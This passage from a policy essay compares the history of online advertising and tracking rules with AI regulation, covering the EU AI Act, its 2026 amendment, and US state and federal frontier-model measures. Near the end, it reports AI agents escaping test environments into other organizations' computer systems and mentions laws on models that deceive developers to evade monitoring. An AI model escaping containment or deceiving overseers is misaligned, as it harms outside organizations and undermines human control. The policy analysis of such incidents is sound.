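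The majority also had good evidence. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had all just bought advertising technology companies and looked like strong competitors. Dozens of firms were competing to fill leftover ad space, and most publishers used several. Harbour's forecast was also only partly right. She expected Google to win mainly by combining data, but the court's 2025 ruling rested on how Google used its exchange and its access to advertisers to hold on to publishers.

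In 2025, Judge Brinkema wrote that Google's purchase of DoubleClick had "helped it establish a dominant position on both sides" of the ad tech business, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. But she ruled that the government hadn't shown the acquisition itself to be anticompetitive. Since the government couldn't prove this with 18 years of hindsight, the FTC would probably have struggled to persuade a court in 2007, when it had only predictions.

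So an outright block would have been hard to justify on what people knew then. Conditions would have been much easier to defend. Harbour wanted the companies to make binding commitments about their data, perhaps including keeping their records separate for a time. The FTC could also have banned Google from tying the ad server to its other products for a number of years. If the majority was right that Google had neither the power nor the incentive to do this, the ban would have restricted Google very little.

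The majority thought it had no basis for imposing conditions because the evidence didn't show that harm was likely. It relied on being able to act later if it turned out to be wrong. The government filed its case more than fifteen years after the vote, and by the time a judge considered separating the companies' products, she thought it was no longer practical.

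## What separated the advertising rules that worked from those that did not

Lateness alone doesn't explain which attempts to limit tracking failed. Waiting made Google's advertising business harder to break up, but Apple changed the default for tracking on iPhones nine years after introducing the identifier that made tracking easy, and the app business continued.

The attempts also differed in what they regulated. Some dealt with a technique, such as the third-party cookie. Others required a procedure, such as showing a notice. Still others aimed at an outcome, such as whether a company may profile a child without a parent's consent.

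| Attempt | Tracking at the time | Did it bind anyone? | Control point? | What it regulated | Who could revise it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie standard, 1997 | New | No | Yes, browsers | Technique | Standards body | Browsers ignored it |
| US children's law, in force since 2000 | New | Yes | No | Outcome | FTC (definitions), Congress (age limit) | Mixed: YouTube stopped behavioral ads on children's videos, but many children lie about their age |
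| US ad networks' principles, 2000 | Growing | Only members | No | Ritual | The industry | Most members left and tracking continued |
| EU cookie rule, 2002 and 2009 | Growing | Yes, with little enforcement | No | Ritual | EU lawmakers | Banners, with easy refusal on some sites after fines |
| Do Not Track, 2009 | Established | No | Partly: browsers sent it, websites could ignore it | Outcome, never defined | Standards body | Advertisers largely ignored it |
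| Apple's defaults, 2017–2021 | Established | Yes, under Apple's own rules | Yes, Safari and iPhones | Technique | Apple | Far fewer people easy to track |
| GDPR, 2018 | Established | Yes, with slow enforcement | No | Outcome | EU lawmakers | Modest fall in trackers; Meta held out for years |
| Google's plan for Chrome, 2020 | Established | No | Yes, Chrome | Technique | Google, later with a regulator's oversight | Dropped |
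| California's browser signal, 2021 | Established | Yes | Only from 2027 | Outcome | State regulators and legislature | Penalties, but limited reach so far |
| EU Digital Markets Act, applied to Meta since 2024 | Established | Yes | Partly: only the largest platforms | Outcome | EU lawmakers | Meta revised its choices within 22 months |

The voluntary schemes all failed, whether tracking was new or established. Making rules legally binding wasn't enough either, since many companies ignored or resisted the EU cookie rule and the GDPR for years. The rules that quickly changed a large company's behavior usually gave someone the power to act against a few important companies, which are much easier to check than millions of websites. Apple had this power over apps, and the European Commission had it over Meta.

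A control point helps only if whoever holds it wants the change or has to make it. Apple earned little from cross-site tracking and Google earned a lot, which is one reason Safari blocks third-party cookies by default and Chrome doesn't.

Rules that only required companies to follow a procedure worked worst, because companies could follow it and keep tracking people. Rules against specific tracking techniques worked when a browser or phone enforced them, though companies could look for substitutes. Rules about outcomes worked better as technology changed, but they needed clear terms. Do Not Track had no clear terms at all, and the GDPR had none for behavioral ads.

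### Untouched practices become too costly to change

The strongest evidence for this claim is the 2026 ruling against breaking up Google's advertising business. The next strongest is the revenue publishers lost when Google tested Chrome without third-party cookies.

The claim implies that late changes of default will fail or do great damage, but the late changes to Safari, iPhone apps and children's videos on YouTube did neither. None of these is a perfect test, because tracking continued elsewhere.

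How hard it is to regulate late seems to depend on what has to be undone. A browser's owner can change a default for everyone at once, but a merged company's combined systems and customers are hard to separate. The claim that late regulation is difficult is therefore too strong for tracking in general, but it is a good warning about mergers. Delay also makes a rule politically harder to pass, because a larger industry has more money to protect and more to spend on protecting it.

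### Early rules fix bad norms

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues generally against early laws for particular technologies. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, so they may lock in early designs and protect the companies that already dominate. Changing the rules is then so slow and legally risky that agencies stop trying, which legal scholars call ossification.

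Early rules do lock in bad norms, but mainly in the parts that only a legislature can change. The age limit of 13 outlasted its sponsor's support for it, and Europe's cookie rule remains in force although the Commission has called it outdated. But the FTC rewrote the definition of personal information in the same children's law that contains the age limit. Such revisions are not unusual for American agencies. Wagner, West and colleagues studied 462 revisions to 183 rules at three agencies in *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017) and found that agencies have many reasons to update rules even when no formal review requires it.

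Dickinson would rather rely on general law that long predates the technology, such as contract and fraud law. The FTC's inquiry into DoubleClick in 2000 is a fair test of this approach. Existing law helped stop the company's plan, but the case depended on an earlier promise to keep the data anonymous. General law offered much less protection against a company that rewrote its privacy policy first, as Google did in 2016.

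### Waiting yields better rules

Some later rules were better. California learned from Do Not Track that websites would ignore a voluntary signal, and the Digital Markets Act settled questions about consent that the GDPR had left open.

But in both cases lawmakers learned from something people had already tried. They learned much less from the years without a rule, or at least changed the law less because of them, as the FTC's voluntary principles of 2009 show. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call a similar pattern at other agencies "learning without changing". The US highway safety agency, for example, published studies on how well its rules worked, but its staff knew of no rule the agency had adjusted using those studies.

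Europe's governments had years to study a browser signal and still rejected it, partly because there was no impact assessment. This suggests that waiting to regulate can help, but only if someone uses the time to test alternatives and has the power to act on the results.

### Timing matters less than whether a rule binds and can be revised

This claim has the best evidence, because two of the comparisons are between measures that are alike in most ways. Do Not Track and California's signal differ mainly in legal force, and the children's age limit and the definition of personal information differ mainly in whether the FTC could revise them.

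This reasoning could be circular, though, because if "binding" just means that companies obeyed, binding rules work by definition. A fairer test is whether the law included penalties when lawmakers passed it. The GDPR did, yet Meta kept its behavioral ads for years without asking for consent. For a rule to work, someone must also be able and willing to enforce it.

Timing can also determine whether a binding rule is possible. In 1996 the advertising networks had little money to fight regulation, but by 2026 the companies opposing Europe's browser signal included some of the largest in the world. Still, a small industry did not guarantee a law, as the FTC found in 2000.

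Revising a rule gives opponents another chance to weaken it. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups may therefore avoid reopening rules, because they expect companies to outspend them each time.

### Lobbying, indifference and free services

Lobbying, rather than timing, could explain many of these results. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the industry it covers. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* summarizes the reason: a few companies with a lot at stake have more incentive to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have a little. This fits the defeat of opt-in consent in 2001 and the industry's later defense of banners, and it helps explain why Congress protected children and not adults. Lobbying explains less about what happened once a rule existed, such as Google changing its banner after the French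 fine.

People rarely changed their cookie settings in the early years, and most accept tracking when a banner makes refusing harder. If they don't understand the choice, this behavior is only weak evidence that they don't mind tracking. Klonick cites an experiment in which 98% of participants agreed to invented terms that required them to give up their firstborn child. She also cites a survey in which 52% of Americans wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy would not share their data, and an estimate that reading every policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year.

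People often refuse tracking when a banner lets them do so with one click, which suggests they are not completely indifferent to it. But a mild dislike of tracking would explain both those refusals and the lack of public pressure for a stricter law.

The most serious of these alternatives is the value of free services. Advertising pays for things people like, and after YouTube removed behavioral ads from children's videos, the creators of those videos produced less. Lawmakers who settled for weak rules may have made a reasonable trade. A rule that reduces tracking achieves its aim, but whether it leaves people better off depends on what they lose.

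### The limits of ten cases

All of these cases come from one industry, and they are well known because people fought over them. They leave out rules that worked quietly and rules that lawmakers wisely never proposed. The cases also aren't independent, since the same companies appear in many of them and later rules copied earlier ones. Sorting the rules into categories also takes judgment, since the children's law, for instance, aims at an outcome but relies on a consent procedure.

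The biggest gap is that we have no web that developed under different rules to compare with ours, so both sides in current debates can cite the same history. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes how supporters of light regulation credit the hands-off policies of the 1990s with creating online commerce, while their critics blame two decades of weak rules on social media for harming mental health and democracy.

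Other technologies have the same problem. Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability in AI*, collect examples of early rules that may have held back the car industry, weak rules that gave false reassurance about nuclear power, and late rules that left radioactive drinks on sale. They note that people dispute all such examples, and conclude that "we may never be truly sure" whether early regulation of AI helps or harms.

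### When is acting early worth the risk?

A simple model helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose lawmakers must decide now whether to regulate a new practice, and let:

- *p* be the chance that the practice needs a rule
- *C* be the cost of an early rule that proves unneeded or wrong
- *H* be the harm the practice does while lawmakers wait
- *D* be the added cost of changing the practice once it is established

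If lawmakers act early and the practice turns out to be harmless, society pays *C*. The expected cost of acting early is therefore (1 − *p*) × *C*. If they wait and the practice turns out to need a rule, society pays both *H* and *D*, so the expected cost of waiting is *p* × (*H* + *D*). Acting early is better when the first cost is lower than the second, which works out to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H* + *D*)

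The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured these costs for online advertising.

| Situation | *C* | *H* | *D* | Act early if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| The practice becomes hard to change | 10 | 5 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Nobody can repeal a bad rule | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Lawmakers can easily revise the rule | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Both the practice and the rule become hard to change | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 |

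Practice lock-in raises *D* and strengthens the case for early action, while rule lock-in raises *C* and weakens it. In the last row the two effects cancel out, leaving the threshold unchanged. People who cite only one kind of lock-in can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same history.

Europe's experience with cookies suggests that lawmakers can get a rule wrong the first time, even when one is needed. The formula does not account for this. Let *q* be the chance that an early rule is the right one, and suppose that a wrong rule costs *C* and prevents none of the harm or the later cost of change. Then *p* × *q*, rather than *p* alone, has to exceed the same threshold. If there is an 80% chance that a practice needs a rule and a 50% chance that lawmakers would choose the right one, the product is 0.40, which is too low to justify acting at the starting point but high enough if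 the rule is easy to revise.

The model assumes that lawmakers who wait will eventually act, but Congress never passed the general privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000. It also doesn't account for who bears each cost, although the people who bear *H* are often not the companies that bear *D*. Finally, it assumes that knowledge accumulates on its own. A rule can produce knowledge, for example by showing which companies comply and what compliance costs, so acting early has a benefit that the formula doesn't count.

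### Can lawmakers keep the cost of a mistake low?

One way to reduce *C* is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, contrary to the common belief that lawmakers nearly always extend them. Temporary laws also grew from about 3% of all legislation in the first parliament to 15% in the nineteenth. But his findings challenged the idea that lawmakers use these laws as experiments to find out what works.

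The Mercatus Center reports that legislatures in several American states renewed most of the agencies and laws that came up for sunset review, but changed many of them in the process. The threat of expiry gave legislators bargaining power.

A 2025 study by Jones and Quandt links sunset laws for state agencies to increases of roughly 27 to 60% in economic output per person, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. An effect that large is hard to believe, and Quandt works for the institute, which favors these laws. The study's conclusions about design are more plausible. Among laws that make individual rules expire, it found the clearest success in Tennessee, where new agency rules lapse within a year unless the legislature renews them. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* warns that sunset dates become "symbolic deadlines" without a credible threat of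 expiry and a serious review.

A sunset clause can also end a good rule. A company that expects a rule to expire in three years may wait instead of rebuilding its business, and the early rule would then do little to reduce *D*.

Review clauses are milder, because they require a report but leave the law in force. Klonick describes the European Union as unusually well equipped to review and update its laws. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) examined 34 laws from four policy areas and found review clauses in 32. But 69 of 85 reviews were late, and the average delay across the sample was just over a year. The European Parliament responded to only 17 of 77 reports within six months, and the Council to 27, although both may have used some of the reports later.

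The auditors give an example of a review that came in time but made no difference. In November 2013, the Commission acknowledged that its emissions tests for cars might not reflect real driving. Two months later, its assessment for a new emissions law did not take this into account. The "Dieselgate" emissions scandal broke in September 2015.

McCray and colleagues looked for American programs that did better. Of 32 initiatives to review existing rules, they found only five that both gathered new evidence and used it to reconsider the rules. The most developed was for air pollution. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Even so, the standard for airborne particles changed as research showed that smaller particles did more damage.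 It first covered all suspended particles, then those smaller than 10 micrometers, and later also those below 2.5 micrometers.

Two features of this program seem to have helped. Outside scientists check the evidence before agency officials decide whether to change the standard, which makes it harder for policy pressures to influence the science. Everyone also knew that another review was coming, which gave Congress a reason to fund ten years of research on the questions the next reviews would have to answer. McCray and colleagues argue that people have little incentive to find out whether a rule works when they regard it as permanent.

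Agencies seldom volunteer to review their own rules. Officials worry that companies will resist a rule that may soon change, that revising it will look like weakness, and that they lack the resources to re-examine old rules while writing new ones. Since Congress had to impose the air quality reviews, lawmakers who want a rule to remain correctable should probably write the review, and the power to act on it, into the original law.

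## Europe's AI Act: an early law revised before it fully applied

The European Union's AI Act has a built-in review, much like the American air quality law. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It can revise the list of high-risk uses itself, but only lawmakers can change the bans.

The Act also came early compared with the rules for online advertising. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, while Europe adopted its opt-in rule for cookies fifteen years after the first cookie. But in July 2026 lawmakers postponed a large part of the Act, six days before that part was due to apply.

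### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by what people use it for. It would have banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. It listed other uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit. Companies selling software for these uses would have had to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make sure a person could step in. Chatbot providers would mostly have had to tell users that they were dealing with a chatbot, and most other uses would have carried no new duties.

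This works well for software with one use, but the same general-purpose model can write a job advertisement, rank the applicants and look for security holes in the employer's website. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for the developers of such models. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have been responsible for risks it could not inspect.

National governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released the chatbot, and the text already covered general-purpose AI but left the details for later. ChatGPT turned general-purpose AI from a side issue into the main dispute. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties for developers of large models. That November, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first, which would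 have been similar to the arrangement American advertising networks had in 2000. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties, the heaviest for the most capable models, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

### What the Act requires of the largest models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the kinds of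 large-scale harm the Commission has in mind.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates this number for a language model:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³, a thirtieth of the threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold.

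Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins and has little room to dispute the result. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* argues that the Act's drafters kept writing rules for the technology of the day, which then changed. They started with deployed systems just before general-purpose models became dominant. They then added a training threshold just before developers began getting better results by letting models do more computation while answering, which the threshold doesn't count.

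The drafters left ways to correct the threshold. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of other features, such as how many people use it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert from a panel of independent scientists can start that process. The Commission can even change the threshold, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Leicht's criticism would be much more serious if changing the threshold required new legislation, as changing the age limit in the American children's law does.

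The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or how much risk is too much. A Code of Practice supplies it. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes down in advance how it will measure severe risks and what level it will accept, tests each new model against that plan, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

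Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. No similar law ever backed the American advertising networks' principles of 2000.

### The amendment of July 2026

The duties for high-risk uses were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. They depend on technical standards that translate phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into something a company can measure. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

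The Commission first wanted the rules to apply once it had confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were ready, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. A flexible date would have matched the reason for the delay more closely, but companies couldn't have planned around it. It might also have rewarded slow work on the standards, since businesses that help write them could gain from a later start.

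Lawmakers separated the AI provisions from the slower negotiations over privacy law to finish before the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
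| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
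| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |

The new ban covers "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It also covers general image generators if people can predictably use them to make such pictures and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that come from the same corporate group as the underlying model, so one regulator can now examine both a chatbot and the model inside it.

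Other changes loosened the law. Most AI in machinery now falls under separate machinery rules, and companies no longer have to guarantee that their staff understand AI, only take measures to help them understand it. But lawmakers kept a requirement that the Commission had proposed dropping, Cooley (2026) notes. If a system falls in a listed high-risk category but the company decides it is not high-risk, the company must still enter it in a public database.

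### Did the law come too early?

The argument that the AI Act came too early starts with lawmakers' own explanation for revising it. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that missing standards and authorities had made compliance "heavier than expected". In 2024 lawmakers had set a date for duties that nobody yet knew how to meet in detail. Companies that prepared on time spent money guessing at the requirements, and lawmakers then extended the deadline, which benefited companies that had ignored it. If lawmakers often postpone deadlines, businesses may learn to wait instead of preparing.

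The opposite reading is that the Act worked as supporters of early, correctable rules hope. Lawmakers found a problem and fixed it before the affected duties applied. The change took about eight months from proposal to law, while the ePrivacy Regulation spent eight years in negotiation and was then abandoned. Lawmakers also kept the model duties on schedule, although these were the newest part of the Act and, in Leicht's view, the part technology had overtaken most often.

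The missing standards are weaker evidence than they seem that Europe passed the Act too early. Standards bodies began writing them because a law was coming, and would probably have had little reason to do so otherwise. If Europe had waited until 2026 to pass the same Act, it might well have faced the same gap in 2028. A more realistic timetable, or an earlier start on the standards, would have addressed the problem more directly than passing the law later.

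The high-risk rules haven't applied to anyone yet. The delay shows that they were hard to prepare for, but it is too early to tell whether they protect job applicants or merely produce paperwork. For now, they are poor evidence on whether early rules fix bad norms.

The correction was also easy, because many businesses and governments wanted more time and a fixed deadline forced everyone to hurry. Tightening a rule despite organized opposition is a harder test of whether a law can adapt. The ban on nudifier apps did tighten the Act, but few people wanted to defend the apps.

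The delay's drawbacks also extend beyond the extra months. If a company lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline. The amendment gives companies 16 more months to put exempt systems on the market, which is a small, legally protected form of practice lock-in.

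### The first enforcement steps

During the first year that model developers had duties under the Act, the AI Office could only engage with them informally. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models and examine them. The Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer a request or answering inaccurately can also lead to enforcement, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

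Some companies announced changes around the time these powers took effect. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that Anthropic would add a hidden watermark to text from future Claude models and that OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data. Because the number of trackers rebounded after the GDPR, these announcements will be better evidence of lasting change if the companies are still following through after a year or two of supervision.

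The Act's first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed that their AI agents, while being tested in the summer of 2026, had got out of test environments and into other organizations' computer systems. The companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

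As of early December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could open one in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It may run into a gap in the law. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. But the Act requires developers of the largest models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could argue that poor containment during testing breaches this duty. This argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it, and Meta's defense of its ads under the GDPR showed that a company can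 gain years from an unsettled legal question.

The criticism that Europe committed too early to the wrong idea applies more to the Act's basic structure than to its late standards. The 2021 proposal borrowed that structure from product safety law, which deals mainly with goods as they go on sale. That is usually the right time to regulate a toaster, but a powerful model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The rules that lawmakers added for such models are still part of the product safety framework.

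Enforcement is better organized than it was under the GDPR. One office supervises every general-purpose model, so a developer can't benefit from being based in a country with a hesitant regulator. There are also few enough companies for the office to know each one. Its resources are a bigger worry. Only 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Under the amendment's preamble, the Commission should provide enough permanent experts, but funding depends on the EU's ordinary budget process.

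### Personal data in AI training

Europe is late on one question, the use of personal data to train AI models. For years, developers have trained language models on web text that includes pages about identifiable people, mostly without asking them. The GDPR applies to this data, but lawmakers wrote it before such training became common. Many developers rely on legitimate interest, the legal ground that Meta tried to use for its ads in 2023. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that this ground could justify training in some cases, if people's rights did not outweigh the company's interests. In May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it, Meta began training on public posts from European users who had not objected.

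The data part of the Digital Omnibus would settle the matter by law. The Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop or operate AI. In April 2026 a Council draft rejected the idea, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the rejection as final. On October 21, however, the governments adopted a version of the proposal as part of their negotiating position.

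People disagree about how much this version would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as confirming current practice, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. The text also confirms people's right to object. The privacy group noyb thinks companies would automatically pass this balancing test. Its *AI* (2026) points out that the right to object already exists, so restating it adds no protection. The group's chair, Max Schrems, calls the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans". Cornelißen's reading fits the legal ground that the text names, but noyb has identified the main danger, which is that regulators could treat the new article as a general permission and so would make the balancing test a formality.

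Some governments had other objections. Stroebele Romero reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology, because lawmakers would then have to amend it for every new one. Spain wanted companies to justify using real people's data and to anonymize it.

A practical argument against requiring consent is that a developer collecting billions of web pages cannot contact everyone mentioned in them. This argument is much weaker for a company like Meta, which can ask its own users at any time. The Commission's proposal applies the same rule to both situations, but lawmakers could require consent where a company already has a direct relationship with the person.

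The Council's rule on sensitive data, such as health records, suggests how established training on personal data has become. Developers may not deliberately collect sensitive data for training, and they must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching others. This is a sensible way to handle existing models, since removing one person's details from a trained model can be very difficult. But it also means that objecting protects people most before training, when most of them don't know that anyone is using their data.

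The Council position that dropped the browser signal for cookies would also make an opt-out the normal rule for AI training, while keeping the opt-in for most tracking cookies. The European Court of Justice rejected Meta's reliance on legitimate interest for its ads, but lawmakers may settle the same question for AI before the court does, and in the companies' favor.

Parliament could still refuse, though developers can keep training in the meantime. According to Stroebele Romero, Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the center-right, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

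## The United States: voluntary commitments, state laws and improvised control of frontier models

The United States had no general AI law to postpone. Federal officials mostly relied on companies' promises and older laws while they waited for clearer evidence of harm, much as the FTC had done with online privacy in 2001. Some states passed laws in the meantime. When the Commerce Department decided in June 2026 to restrict two powerful models, it had to use an export law.

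### From promises to state laws

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous behavior before release, to publish what the models could and could not do, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments set no specific penalty for breaking them.

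In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was 53%, and only 17% for protecting model weights. Companies have good reasons not to disclose security details, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. The FTC had the same problem in 2000, when it took websites' privacy statements at face value.

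President Biden added a binding duty by executive order in October 2023. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, had to report the training and their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the duty lasted less than fifteen months.

California's legislature tried to go much further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill aimed mainly at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how they were used, and he wanted rules based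 on evidence about where the technology was heading.

Newsom then asked a group of academics to study the question. They reported in June 2025, and he signed a new law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which the state legislature later amended to resemble California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 |
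| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same companies |
| Safety policy | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

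Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California is one of the few cases in this history where someone used the delay to learn something. The delay also produced a bill that the governor would sign, but it is less clear that it produced a better rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills after the veto put more weight on transparency and less on liability. SB 53 lacks two of the strongest parts of SB 1047, the annual audit and the duty to hold back a dangerous model. Members of Congress are now trying to write versions of both into federal law.

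The state laws also have a gap in what companies must report. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that many of the incidents they cover involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fit neither description, and this is roughly what happened in the incidents that Europe's AI Office is examining. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions in the state's law every year, but only the legislature can make them.

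### Should federal law override the states?

Opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to get Congress to override, or preempt, them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that a committee tied the ban to federal broadband money to get it through the Senate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

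The next attempt to override state laws came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could invalidate all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought the override was so broad that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good.

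Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override in July, when they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the bill, explained that it would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December Trahan had revised the bill again, and it no longer overrode stronger state laws.

Companies can fairly complain about having to follow fifty different laws, but the complaint is weaker here than in many fields because the California and New York laws are so similar. The advertising record also gives a reason to be wary of preemption. Because Congress never passed a general privacy law, California was free to make a browser signal binding and later to require browsers to offer it. A weak federal law that overrode the states would have prevented both steps, and Congress might not have returned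 to the subject for decades. Preemption would be less risky if the federal law let an agency tighten the rules.

### Eighteen days in June

The federal government's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an executive order on such models and invited technology executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed the signing in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

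The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

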